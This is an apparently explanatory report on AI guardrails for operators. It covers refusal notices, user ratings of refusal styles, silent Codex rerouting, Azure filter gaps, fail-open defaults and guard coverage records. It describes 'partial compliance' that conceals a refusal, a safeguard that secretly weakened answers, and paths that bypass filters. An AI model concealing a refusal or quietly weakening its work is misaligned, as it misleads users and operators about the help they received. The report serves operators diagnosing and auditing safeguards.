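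Users who appeal may still not learn which rule they supposedly broke. One participant interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) described users who waited for a review and were then told only that the platform had restored the content or confirmed the violation.

The DSA's duty does not obviously extend to an AI assistant that declines a request, since the assistant isn't restricting something the user has posted. An operator can still use the list, but it should also check that each notice gives the recipient enough information to correct the problem or write a specific appeal, since a form can have every field completed and still not do this.

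### How people rate different refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested five ways of responding to a questionable request. In one example, a user asks a chatbot for some classic jokes. The chatbot can comply fully by telling one, refuse directly, refuse and explain that humour may offend, or redirect the user to comedy films. In the fifth option, which the researchers call partial compliance, it remarks that humour has been part of human culture for centuries but tells no joke. It seems to cooperate and never mentions that it has declined.

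The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States. Each used four chatbots and made two requests to each, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious motive, which gave 3,840 ratings. In the joke example, participants imagined either compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Some participants saw the chatbots refuse the malicious requests and answer the harmless ones, while others saw the reverse. Participants rated every response on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the average scores implied by the published regression results.

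| Response | Transparency | Frustration | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.52 |
| Partial compliance | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.11 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 4.25 | 4.61 | 2.84 |
| Redirection | 3.58 | 4.57 | 2.78 |
| Direct refusal | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.07 |

Adding an explanation to a refusal raised the transparency score by about 1.5 points but lowered frustration by only about 0.5. Operators should therefore expect explanations to improve customers' understanding more than their mood. Explanations are still worthwhile, because a customer who understands a refusal can do something about it, even while annoyed.

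Participants rated partial compliance, which withholds the answer and conceals the refusal, as slightly more transparent than an open refusal with a reason. The 0.16 difference may be due to chance, but even similar scores show that ratings are a poor measure of openness, because people can't mark a response down for concealment they haven't noticed. The hidden Fable safeguard might have scored well on the same survey.

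Ratings are also a poor measure of safety. Participants preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious, which Zheng and colleagues call concerning. They recommend partial compliance as the refusal style users like best, but warn that such answers might still contain harmful information or make a harmful aim seem legitimate. Training a model to maximise these ratings could make it help attackers or mislead other users.

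The experiment also leaves out the main problem for operators. Participants were playing a role and reading prepared answers, and nothing depended on whether they received a joke. If the invented firm's software sent a model a complaint to classify and received three pleasant sentences about the history of customer service, it might record the task as completed. A flat refusal would be ruder, but the firm could write a program to detect it.

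### What developers ask of a model that declines

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should think and behave, rules out this kind of concealment. Under the January 2026 version, Claude may decline all or part of a task but should be open about doing so, and shouldn't deliver a weaker result while pretending otherwise. It doesn't always have to give its reasons. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can seek help elsewhere.

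The constitution therefore treats the fact of a refusal differently from the reason for it, which fits the evidence on disclosure well. An operator might have a good reason to keep its instructions confidential, but it has much less reason to let a customer believe that no help exists.

About five months later, an Anthropic safeguard secretly weakened Claude's answers, which the constitution tells Claude not to do. This doesn't strictly contradict the constitution, because the constitution is about the model's choices and Anthropic applied the safeguard from outside. But an operator who received a weakened answer would hardly have cared about the distinction. Developers should hold their safeguards to the same standard of openness they set for their models.

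The Model Spec plays a similar role for OpenAI's models, and its February 2025 edition gave more cautious advice about giving reasons. Under that edition, a model that declines should ideally cite the rule it can't break, without preaching or implying that the user has bad intentions. If it is uncertain, it should apologize briefly and avoid explaining too much.

That is reasonable advice for a conversation, where an explanation can easily sound like an accusation. But a bare apology is of little use in an operator's log. The firm could instruct its model to save a reason code in a field hidden from the customer whenever it apologises. The code would be only the model's own account, but it would let the firm count refusals without searching for apologetic phrases.

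Both documents describe what developers want from training, but a model can fall short, so neither guarantees anything about a particular response. An operator that depends on a model refusing openly should test for this on its own tasks.

### Different reasons for different readers

The user's message and the staff's record can come from the same decision. AWS already gives policy names only to people in the same organisation. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard from the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group, describes a more general method. It lets one program query another about whether to permit an action. The response contains a true-or-false decision and can include a "context" with further information.

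In one of the standard's examples, the context contains two explanations of the same denial. `reason_admin` reads "Request failed policy C076E82F", and `reason_user` reads "Insufficient privileges. Contact your administrator". The administrator can look up the policy, and the user learns whom to ask without seeing the policy ID.

The firm could use the same structure for the €140 refund:

```json
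{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "reason_admin": {
      "403": "refund-limit version 7: 140 EUR exceeds 100 EUR"
    },
    "reason_user": {
      "403": "A colleague must approve this refund. Reference: r-48213"
    }
  }
}
```

With the reference number in the customer's message, support staff can find the full record if the customer calls to complain.

The two fields are only an example. The standard leaves the format of the context to implementers, so two compliant products might use different field names. Both explanations also arrive in the same response, so the receiving program has to remove the administrator's version before showing anything to the customer. This needs particular care with an AI assistant, because a model that reads the whole response may repeat the policy name and the limit to the customer.

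The standard's true-or-false decision can also hide a malfunction. If the system can't evaluate one of several requests sent together, it returns false for that request, just as it would for a real denial, and may put the error in the context. A program that discards the context to protect confidential information would then lose the only sign of the malfunction. The firm should convert such errors into a separate message for the user, such as "We couldn't check this refund. Please try again in a few minutes."

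Administrators also have reason to see the exact policy, because some blocks will result from their own mistakes, and a message written for customers would hide those mistakes. *AuthZEN Access Request* (2026), a draft extension of the standard, observes that in traditional systems a denial while the software is running is uncommon and typically indicates a misconfiguration. That assumption would be unsafe for AI guards, which block legitimate and illegitimate requests every day.

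Sometimes the customer should learn even less. Suppose the firm suspects that a customer has claimed for the same broken bottle five times. The assistant can say that a person will review the refund without mentioning the suspected fraud, at least until someone has checked it. It shouldn't invent a technical fault, because the customer would keep trying and the support team might look for an outage that doesn't exist.

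Providers have a harder task because an attacker can become an operator by opening a developer account. They can't assume that every API customer should get administrator-level detail about their classifiers, but they can give all customers the outcome and category and reserve scores for verified organisations. Configurable filters are different because the operator already knows the threshold it chose.

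The table applies these distinctions to the denial record and adds scores and generated explanations. The guard's owner is the provider if the guard is one of the provider's classifiers, or the responsible team if it is one of the firm's rules.

| Field | End user | Operator's staff | Guard's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Yes, in plain words, including any fallback | Yes, including failed checks | Yes |
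| Layer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rule and version | A plain description, if the user can act on it | Exact for the firm's own rules; at least the category for a provider's classifier | Yes |
| Owner | No, only a contact | Yes | Yes |
| Cause class | Only whether to change the request, wait or appeal | Yes, with the evidence for it | Yes |
| Scope and duration | Yes, as far as it affects the user | Yes | Yes |
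| Retry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score and threshold | No for classifiers; a simple limit if the rule still works once people know it | For filters the firm can adjust, or after verification by the provider | Yes |
| Generated explanation | No | Yes, marked as generated | Yes, marked as generated |

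## Finding the cause of a block

A denial record gives an operator's staff a starting point but seldom identifies the cause of the block. Meanwhile, a customer or colleague is waiting, and often the quickest way to get them working again is to loosen whichever setting the staff can easily change. Research on ordinary access control shows how often people do this and how much it helps to give them better information.

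### How administrators fix denials

*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) used cases from online forums and mailing lists to study what happens after a system denies access to somebody who should have it. In 38.1% of those cases, the fix granted too much access and so introduced a security misconfiguration, according to *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou). Xu and colleagues found that many of these mistakes came from trial and error, and they put much of the blame on messages that gave administrators too little information.

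People are more likely to ask a forum about a denial they can't explain, so the rate for all denials is probably lower. But the mistakes are easy to miss, since users rarely complain about having too much access. Forums can also spread bad fixes. In one thread about the Apache web server, the answer with the most votes was to disable access control completely.

The difficulty continued after 2017. *Mapping the Cloud* (2026) analysed about 251,900 Stack Overflow posts on cloud security and privacy, written between 2008 and 2024, and found that insufficient documentation was one of the problems. The study covers what people struggle with but doesn't measure how often their fixes are unsafe.

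Shen and colleagues tried to improve the messages. In one of their examples, a user could not download a video from a file server, and the log contained only "Permission denied". The administrator guessed at several fixes, some of which gave more people access. The cause was a single setting, `deny_file`, which lists patterns of file names that the server blocks.

They then looked at five widely used server programs. Under default settings, the programs logged nothing at between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where they could deny access. Many of the existing messages left out who had been refused, what they had tried to do, or which file or table was involved. In most cases, that information was available in the same part of the code as the check.

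Their tool, SECLOG, searches a program's code for these places and identifies what the log should include. Developers had accepted 70 of the 114 messages the team proposed. *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* (Shen, 2022) describes a test in which 32 administrators worked on six real problems from a file server and a database, with 30 minutes for each. Participants made 27 insecure fixes with the original logs and one with the improved logs. Diagnosis took 64.2% less time on average with the improved logs.

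The same team's second tool, *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou), also helps people choose between fixes. It runs a copy of the system, switches off the access checks in one component at a time and replays the denied request. If the request still fails with a component's checks off, the tool moves on to another component. Multiview then tries several changes, keeps those that grant the least access, and replays other requests to show what else each change would allow.

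For example, if a volunteer called Alice needs to read the applications for 2021, a rule for the 2021 folder can give her access. Adding her to the staff group would also work, but it would let her read everything else that staff can.

In Multiview's test, 11 professionals and 9 graduate students worked on five real problems. The share of insecure fixes fell from 44% to 2%, or from 22 to 1 out of 50 if each method covered half the attempts, and diagnosis time fell by 62%. The tool by itself diagnosed 89 of 112 real cases.

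These effects are large, but the tests were small and the tools' developers ran them. The problems also had a definite rule to find, which a classifier's block does not. The results therefore support naming the rule behind a block in a firm's own filter and tool permissions, as AWS now does for its policies, more than they support anything an operator can do about a provider's classifier. Still, testing a fix in a copy and checking what else it allows are sensible in both cases.

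### The procedure

An operator should collect evidence first, then run tests that change nothing, and alter settings last.

1. Save the evidence. Keep the request identifier, the complete response, the exact input, the model, the settings and the time with its time zone. The input includes any files or search results that the software attached. OpenAI tells customers to leave passwords and proprietary data out of what they send to support, so the operator needs a full private copy and a redacted one. Saving the evidence rules out nothing, but without it later tests may compare two different requests.

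2. Find the layer. If the provider never received the request, its classifier and the model are ruled out. If the provider returned a normal answer and the customer saw an apology, the operator's own output filter is the likely source. An apology in ordinary text, with no marker for a block, suggests that the model declined. The operator should also check whose access failed. In many systems, the account that a database turns away belongs to the application and not to the person complaining, so one denial can affect everybody.

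3. Read the reason code. A timeout code rules out a policy decision, and a named rule can be compared with the request. A classifier's category shows which policy to read but can't rule out a mistake. Sometimes there is no code. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a Codex user describes a warning that identified neither the prompt behind it nor the part of the usage policy that applied. A missing code rules out nothing, and the operator has to go on to the next steps.

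4. Check recent changes and the provider's status page. If the blocks began before a release, the release didn't start them. A provider's incident is a plausible cause only if its time, its model and its symptoms all match. An empty status page is weak evidence, since a provider may take days to acknowledge a fault, as Microsoft did with Copilot.

5. Repeat the request unchanged. If it fails every time, a momentary timeout is ruled out, but a lasting fault is not. If it now passes, a fixed rule that always stops that input is ruled out, unless somebody has changed the rule. The remaining candidates include a fault that has passed, a limit that has reset and a classifier score close to the threshold. A few attempts are enough, because providers may count repeated blocks against the account. Nobody should repeat a request that plainly broke a rule, and requests that trigger actions belong in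 a test system, where they can't pay the same refund twice.

6. Compare an account or path with known settings. The operator sends the same request through another account, region or deployment and changes one thing at a time. If both attempts fail in the same way, the difference between them is probably not the cause. In March 2026 Codex users lost access to two models, and some wondered whether OpenAI had downgraded free accounts. *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded* (2026) collects reports of the same error from a business plan and from a paid account activated that day, which made a limit on free accounts a poor explanation.

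7. Confirm with the rule's owner. The record shows what a rule did, and only its owner can say what it was for. The answer separates an intended block from a false block or a misconfiguration. For a provider's classifier, this means a support request, and the answer may never come.

8. Make the smallest fix. It should allow the request that failed and as few others as possible. The operator should note the old value so that it can undo the change. If the provider's classifier made the mistake, the right fix may be a report or an application to an access programme for verified users, with no change to the operator's settings at all.

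9. Verify the fix in both directions. The saved request should now pass, and a set of requests that the policy prohibits should still fail. If one of those passes, the fix is too broad, even though the complaint has gone away.

Most blocks don't need all nine steps. If a €100 limit blocks a €140 refund, the investigation can end after the third step unless someone disputes the limit. The later steps are for blocks that nobody can explain, or for a sudden rise in blocks that each look ordinary.

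Switching guards off one at a time, as Multiview does, can mislead the operator in the sixth step. If two guards would both block a request, switching off either one leaves it blocked, and the operator might wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. It is safer to also test each guard with the others switched off. These tests belong in a copy of the system with no customers on it, because switching off a guard in the live system leaves customers without its protection.

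### Triggers outside the latest message

The trigger for a block may be in a file, a search result or the assistant's memory rather than in the user's last message, where staff naturally look first. Anthropic also checks content from connectors, which link Claude to other services, so an employee's request to summarize a shared folder might be blocked because of one document a colleague wrote a year ago.

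To find such a trigger, the operator can rerun the saved request in a test system, removing one source at a time. If the request is blocked with a particular document but passes without it, the user's words alone were not enough to cause the block, though they may have contributed, since a classifier can react to a combination. The operator can then send the request and the document to the guard's owner.

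This test works only if the operator saved the text that the model read. A web search can return different pages an hour later, so sending the same question again doesn't repeat the same request. The block might disappear because the page that triggered it has dropped out of the results, and staff would blame a temporary fault. Two employees can also get different outcomes from identical questions because the assistant remembers different things about them, which looks like a restriction on one person's account. Repeating the question on the same account with memory off would help distinguish between these two explanations.

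A block may also come from an earlier message in the conversation. Software usually resends the earlier turns with each new message, so a guard may read a blocked request several times. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to the original model after a fallback may trigger another one if the request that caused the first is still in the conversation. This could happen even if the user's new question is harmless.

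The record would show a block on the later, harmless question, and a reviewer who read only that question would report a false block. The reviewer can check by asking the question in a new conversation. If it passes there, the question alone didn't cause the block. Claude's apps also keep the less capable model selected for the rest of the conversation after a fallback, so an answer from that model is evidence of a new block only if a new notice comes with it.

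Operators should count conversations as well as blocks, because 40 blocks could come from 40 customers or from 8 customers who each tried five times.

### The Codex rerouting of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 a Codex subscriber noticed that the agent had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different. The subscriber had requested GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's newest coding model. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes how the subscriber turned on detailed logs and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the model field of a response. The response's status was "completed" and its error field was empty.

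The log showed that another model had answered, so the subscriber wasn't imagining a difference or seeing ordinary variation in GPT-5.3-Codex's output. But the part of the log that the subscriber published doesn't include a reason for the switch. A capacity shortage, a wrong setting, a safety check or a bug could have caused it.

The capacity shortage that OpenAI (2026) recorded on its status page for 10 February does not fit the logged response. It lasted about 105 minutes, occurred over two days earlier, caused conversations to fail, and affected GPT-5.2, the model that the subscriber was getting. However, a fault can switch models. GitHub's *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026) describes an incident that July in which an upstream provider returned errors and GitHub automatically rerouted traffic. A different name in the model field therefore does not prove that a safety check caused the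 switch.

OpenAI's own statements show that it had a policy. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its framework for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but chose the stricter safeguards as a precaution. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, 5 February, announced automated monitors for suspicious activity and warned that people doing cybersecurity-related work might be affected "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". It didn't mention that a different model might answer their requests.

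A reply quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, links the monitors to GPT-5.2. The person who posted the reply didn't name its author, but it reads like a message from OpenAI staff. It refers to users "being rerouted due to these checks", invites them to verify their identity, and says that OpenAI plans to add notifications throughout Codex. If the reply is genuine, OpenAI intended the rerouting but hadn't yet added notices everywhere, so for some users this was a silent block. It seems to have been silent because the product was unfinished, unlike the hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

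By April the arrangement was clearer. According to OpenAI's documentation, as summarised by Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a flagged request goes to GPT-5.2, the user sees a notice, and the model field shows the change. After repeated flags, all of the account's requests can go to GPT-5.2, so a harmless request could get the weaker model because of what the user asked the day before. thezvi also notes in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI tracked accounts by risk level and often required identity checks for work with both defensive and offensive uses.

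The cause is harder to establish. OpenAI had warned that its classifiers would affect some legitimate work, so it expected some false blocks. Vaughan cites one from April, when a user was flagged during routine work on an interface with no security content. OpenAI's staff replied that the report would help them tune the classifier. In February, some users also blamed a bug that had flagged people by mistake and that OpenAI had supposedly fixed. Neither the announcement nor the quoted reply confirms that there was a bug.

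So the rerouting was policy, OpenAI apparently meant to add the missing notice, and a separate bug is plausible but unconfirmed. The cause in the subscriber's own case is still unknown. A later comment in the same discussion reports that the rerouting had come back even though the commenter had verified their identity. Verification may not have taken effect, it may not have covered that work, or something may still have been broken.

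A user in this position could still narrow down the cause by sending a trivial test request and reading the model field, as Vaughan suggests. If GPT-5.2 answers that too, the content of the working session isn't the immediate cause, and a restriction on the account or a general fault is more likely. If GPT-5.3-Codex answers, that rules out an account-wide restriction, and something in the session probably set off the check. The published log also contains a response identifier and an exact time, which OpenAI's support would need to look up the decision.

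### Unexplained blocks on Azure

The two Azure customers whose requests got unexplained apologies had even less information about the cause. Neither Yoshioka, whose request was the name of a Japanese cake, nor Mujtaba, whose assistant wouldn't book medical appointments, reported seeing a filter category. Yoshioka had turned off every content filter, which ruled out the filters a customer can adjust, but the cause could still have been the model itself or another check that Microsoft runs.

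The test program that Yoshioka posted prints only the text of the response and its status, "incomplete". OpenAI's response format also has a field called `incomplete_details`, which is visible in the Codex log and is the obvious place to look for a reason. Printing the whole response would have been easy, but the thread never mentions doing that or checking `incomplete_details`.

The program also has a switch that sends the request directly to OpenAI instead of Azure. If OpenAI's service had refused the same word, Azure's filters couldn't have been the only cause. A normal answer would have suggested that the cause was on Azure's side, although the two services might have been running different versions of the model. The support moderator may well be right that the model itself refused, but nobody in the thread tested that explanation.

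Mujtaba ended the refusals by moving the deployment to another region. Someone replied that the old region might have returned a generic refusal instead of a proper error, in which case a malfunction would have looked exactly like a policy refusal.

The move is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new deployment may also have had a different filter configuration or a slightly different model version, and several days had passed since the first complaint. Mujtaba could have kept the old deployment running, given both the same settings, and sent the same request to each within a few minutes. A failure in only one region would have ruled out the wording of the request and any policy that applies everywhere. Success in both would have suggested that the problem had gone away by itself.

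The advice in this thread was mixed. The moderator's suggestion to create a new filter with the lowest threshold was a proper test, since it changes one thing and is easy to undo. Switching off attack detection in a copy of the system could also have been a test, but the reply that recommended switching it off presented this as a fix. Nobody first asked whether the response included Azure's usual `content_filter` marker. If it didn't, the filters were probably not involved, and there was no reason to weaken them.

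### When blocks rise from 110 to 600

Suppose the invented firm releases a new version of its assistant on a Monday evening. On Tuesday its guards block 600 of the usual 10,000 requests, up from the normal 110. Some staff suspect the provider, others think the firm is under attack, and the sales team wants the filter switched off until someone finds the cause.

The denial records show where the increase is:

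| Layer | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's classifier | 60 | 61 |
| Firm's own filter | 35 | 527 |
| Tool permission policy | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 110 | 600 |

The provider's classifier can't have caused the rise, and the provider's status page lists no incident. The small fall in tool blocks may be a side effect, because a conversation that stops early never reaches a refund request.

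Nearly all the extra blocks from the firm's filter are in the same category, dangerous chemicals. The filter's version and threshold are the same as on Monday, so nobody has changed the rule. Grouping the records by conversation shows that the 492 extra blocks come from only 123 conversations, an average of four each. In most of them, the first block follows a question about a cleaning product, and the next three follow messages such as "hello?" and "can I speak to a person".

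The firm saved the full input for ten of the first blocks. It resends these inputs in a test system and all ten fail again, which rules out a brief fault. It then sends the same ten customer messages through Sunday's version of the assistant with the same filter, and all ten pass. Since the messages and the filter are the same, something in the release caused the blocks, not a change in what customers ask for.

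The release notes list several changes, including that the assistant now looks up the manufacturer's safety sheet when a customer mentions a cleaning product. The sheet for the drain cleaner contains long warnings about toxic fumes. When the sheet is removed and nothing else in the new version is changed, all ten requests pass. The words that set off the filter came from the sheet, not from the customers. Because the software resends the whole conversation with each message, the filter scans the sheet again even when the customer writes only "hello?".

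At this point it looks like a false block, and the firm could start collecting examples to retune the classifier. But the filter team explains that the rule is meant to cover customers' questions and the assistant's replies, not the firm's own approved documents. The release had pasted each sheet into the same field as the customer's message, so the filter treated the manufacturer's warnings as the customer's words. The cause is a misconfiguration, and retuning the classifier would have made it worse at checking what customers ask and what the assistant replies.

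Switching off the category would end the firm's complaints but also let through the requests that the rule exists to stop. Raising the threshold would let some of those requests through too, and this would be harder to notice. Exempting all attached text would be too broad, because customers can attach their own files. The smallest fix is to put the safety sheets in a separate field and exempt only sheets from the firm's approved collection, while the filter continues to check the customer's message and the assistant's reply.

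A programmer makes the change in the test system, and the ten saved requests pass. The firm then sends 40 requests that the policy prohibits, half of them with a safety sheet attached. The 20 without a sheet all fail, as they should, but the 20 with a sheet all pass because the change exempts the entire input, including the customer's message, whenever a sheet is present.

If the firm had stopped after the first test, its dashboard would have shown blocks returning to normal, while any customer who mentioned a cleaning product could have requested anything in that category without being blocked. The programmer narrows the exemption to the sheet's own field. This time all 40 prohibited requests are blocked and the ten legitimate ones still pass.

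The firm releases the fix on Wednesday morning, and that day's total is 171 blocks. Conversations that began before the fix still have a sheet in the old place, so they keep setting off the filter until customers close them. On Thursday the total is 112. The filter team changes the cause in the affected records from "undetermined" to "misconfiguration" so that nobody later counts those 492 blocks as evidence against the classifier. It also keeps the original entries.

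## Checking that passed requests were really checked

The invented firm could trace its 492 extra blocks because each one left a record, but requests that pass may not leave one. If a message that the firm's filter should have caught goes through, the filter may have read and approved it, timed out, or applied last month's rule. The message may also have arrived by a route that the filter doesn't cover. In each case the customer gets an answer and the number of blocks stays the same.

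### Azure's unfiltered successes

On Azure, very little distinguishes a checked reply from one that went out while the filter was down or too slow. Both have status 200 and an ordinary finish reason. Microsoft marks the unchecked reply only with an error object in the filter results:

```json
"content_filter_results": {
  "error": {
    "code": "content_filter_error",
    "message": "The contents are not filtered"
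  }
}
```

Microsoft advises operators to check that there is no such object. This is a weak test, because a response whose replies all pass may also contain no moderation details. A program that found nothing would then treat the result as good, even if it had looked in the wrong place.

In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, henry_coding101 (2025) describes putting a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting on a blocklist because the model didn't recognise it as sensitive. The blocklist stopped prompts containing the term, but a reply containing it got through with the finish reason "stop". The response had an error object in a field called `content_filter_result`, but the field in Microsoft's documentation, `content_filter_results`, was empty. A program written from the documentation would have recorded the reply as clean.

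People who answered the post suggested checking the blocklist's pattern, the usage limits and the region, but nobody established the cause. If the filter never ran on the reply, correcting the pattern could not have helped.

The same response did contain good evidence about the prompt. It rated the prompt "safe" in all four harm categories and showed that the blocklist had found nothing. An operator's software can therefore sort Azure's successful responses into three groups, with separate entries for the prompt and the reply:

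| What the response contains | What to record |
|---|---|
| A rating for each category | Checked and allowed |
| An error object, in either field | Not checked |
| Neither | Unknown |

If a deployment returns no details for clean replies, most of its traffic will be "unknown", and the operator will need evidence from another source.

### Paths that a guard misses

The filter that never acted on Klymok's agent had a different problem. In September 2025, a Microsoft moderator told Lasse (2025) that filters could not be attached to agents, but that a filter on the underlying model would cover the agent. Klymok set up the filter this way in December. The moderator who replied to Klymok blamed the agent's path and said Microsoft's product team was looking into similar reports.

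That diagnosis is plausible but not fully supported by the thread. Klymok had reported failures in both the Playground and the API, and never mentioned a successful test in "Try it out", the window where the filter supposedly worked. The moderator sensibly proposed confirming which deployment the agent calls, then sending the same text to that deployment directly. If Azure blocks the direct request but not the agent's, the fault is in the agent's path. The moderator also suggested running the text through Azure's separate Content Safety service until Microsoft fixed the problem.

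Microsoft now lets operators assign guards to agents, and an agent without its own guards inherits the model's. But the control that checks whether a reply is supported by its source documents works only for models and has no effect on agents, even if both use the same configuration. The guards also don't cover agents built outside Microsoft's agent service, including those an operator has registered in Microsoft's control panel.

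Other products have similar gaps. Google's Model Armor screens prompts and replies, but Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* warns that this integration doesn't support screening prompts that contain documents such as PDFs. AISIX is a gateway, a program that passes requests between a firm's software and its model providers. According to its documentation, *Guardrail Behavior*, AISIX doesn't screen uploaded files under any settings, and its usage records don't show that they were skipped.

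A guard can also stop covering some requests without anyone editing it. In AISIX, a guard attached to the `openai/*` entry covers every OpenAI model reached through that entry. If someone later adds a separate entry for `openai/gpt-4o`, requests for that model no longer go through the guard.

Sometimes a guard runs but receives nothing to check. In LiteLLM, another gateway, a fault left text guards scanning an empty payload on one interface, although they worked on the ordinary chat interface. An empty text breaks no rule, so the guards presumably approved it every time. LiteLLM's *v1.91.3* fixed the fault. *v1.90.4*, which fixed it on an older version, lists Azure's Content Safety and a tool for detecting leaked secrets among the affected guards.

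### Failing open and failing closed

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, lets operators choose whether a guard fails open or closed. Before accepting a change, it can send the change to an outside program, called an admission webhook, for approval. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes a setting, `failurePolicy`, that controls what happens if the webhook times out or returns an unrecognised error. "Ignore" lets the change through, and "Fail", the default, rejects it. Kubernetes waits 10 seconds for a response unless the operator sets a different limit between 1 and 30 seconds.

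A guard that fails closed can cause a wider outage when it stops responding. Jetstack's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes an upgrade that needed a small change to a settings file. The webhook that had to approve the change wasn't responding, so one of the cluster's control servers crashed repeatedly, and all the tenants lost service. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* describes how a cluster can lose all its machines, including those running the guard. Adding a new machine requires the guard's approval, so the cluster can't recover until someone deletes the guard's configuration.

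The default in Gatekeeper, Open Policy Agent's guard for Kubernetes, is therefore defensible. Gatekeeper fails open and relies on a later audit to find violations. Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation* recommends the same for webhooks that apply to everything in a cluster. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* applies the idea more narrowly, to webhooks that modify requests. These can fail open if a separate check validates the final result.

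A later audit works well in Kubernetes because a bad object stays in the cluster, where someone can find and remove it. An AI operator can't take back a reply that a customer has read, but after an outage it can run the filter over stored replies and work out which customers to contact.

AI guard libraries have no common default for what happens when a guard can't run. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library calls the default mode "fail-safe", although it fails open. If a guard can't run, for instance because someone has mistyped the name of its model, the request continues and the result is `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same as for a harmless request. With the name mistyped, the guard would never run, but its log would show no problem. Mend's library has the same default but adds `execution_failed=True`, so software can distinguish a guard that couldn't run from one that found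 nothing wrong. Both libraries have a strict mode that raises an error instead.

Defaults can differ within one product. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a guard that fails open by default and logs `guardrail_failed_to_respond`. LiteLLM also treats an unusable answer from this guard, such as a missing score or one above 1, as a failed check. LiteLLM sets PromptGuard to fail closed by default, and its *PANW Prisma AIRS* gives the same default for Palo Alto Networks' guard. But PromptGuard runs only on requests that ask for it unless the operator changes another setting. An operator that replaced Cygnal with PromptGuard could therefore make its checks stricter during outages but stop checking requests that don't ask for the guard.

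Upgrades can also change defaults. AISIX failed open until version 0.11.0 and now fails closed, so a firm that had never touched the setting would first notice the change when an outage stopped its traffic. Operators should set it explicitly, even when they agree with the default.

Whether a filter should fail open or closed depends on how much harm a missed block does compared with a needless one. The invented firm's own filter blocks 35 of 10,000 requests on a normal day. If it goes down for half an hour and traffic is even, about 208 requests arrive, and the filter would have blocked fewer than one of them. Failing open does less harm overall if a missed block is less than about 286 times as harmful as turning away an ordinary request (10,000 divided by 35). A filter for rude language easily meets that condition, but one that keeps a customer's card number out of somebody else's chat probably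 doesn't.

This calculation assumes that the failure is unrelated to the requests' content. If senders can cause the failure, the requests that pass unchecked won't be a typical sample, and the guard should fail closed.

Failing closed also makes sense when a delay does little harm and the action is hard to reverse. A customer loses little by waiting ten minutes for a refund, but money paid out by mistake may be impossible to recover. OpenAI advises operators whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to fail closed when no human or automated reviewer is available to check the tool calls. The denial record should then show the outcome as Indeterminate rather than Deny. Kubernetes similarly separates refusals from failures in its count of rejections. In its example, 13 rejections were genuine refusals and 2 came from webhooks that had failed.

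### A record of every check

A guard that fails open needs a way to show which requests it did check. The simplest is a short record for every request that passes, much like the denial record for those that don't:

```json
{
  "request_id": "r-48377",
  "path": "website_chat",
  "guard": "firm_filter",
  "rule": { "id": "dangerous-chemicals", "version": 12 },
  "characters": { "sent": 412, "checked": 412 },
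  "decision": "permit"
}
```

AWS already supplies most of these values for its configurable filters. Its *GuardrailAssessment* includes the identifier and version of the guard applied, and its *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* gives the number of characters guarded and the total number of characters.

The character counts would have exposed LiteLLM's fault, since the record would have shown 412 characters sent and none checked. The program that calls the guard has to count the characters sent, because a guard that received an empty text would report zero for both.

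The version number in each record shows which requests were checked against old rules. Open Policy Agent notes that when a firm runs more copies of a guard, it may take longer for all of them to enforce a new rule. Suppose the firm runs 20 copies of its filter and releases version 13 at noon. If 5% of the records made at four o'clock still show version 12, one copy has probably failed to update.

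Recording only the failures is less work but leaves gaps. AISIX adds a reason to its usage record when a guard fails open, but its documentation warns that an empty reason doesn't prove that the guard read everything. On some routes, AISIX replaces text it can't decode and scans what is left without noting the loss. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that Google's platform can skip screening and continue when Model Armor is unavailable, so a successful reply with no sign of a block doesn't prove that screening ran. According to Google Cloud, operators have to turn on its logging service to see the screening results.

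### Coverage on each path

The coverage rate is the number of requests with a verdict divided by the total number of requests. The total has to come from somewhere other than the guard, such as the gateway's log or the provider's bill. Otherwise a request that never reached the guard would be missing from both numbers, and coverage would be 100% however many requests skipped the guard.

Suppose the firm also lets customers email its assistant, and the programmer who built the email route forgot to connect the filter:

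| Path | Requests | With a verdict | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website chat | 8,200 | 8,200 | 100% |
| Phone app | 1,600 | 1,600 | 100% |
| Email | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |

The total could easily pass for an occasional timeout. Only the separate rows show that one path has no guard.

Some requests will lack a verdict for good reasons. The provider's classifier blocks 60 requests a day, and these produce no complete reply for the firm to check, so coverage of replies can't exceed 99.4% even if the firm checks every complete reply. The firm should mark these requests "stopped earlier" and leave them out of the calculation. Otherwise, a small number of missed checks could go unnoticed among them.

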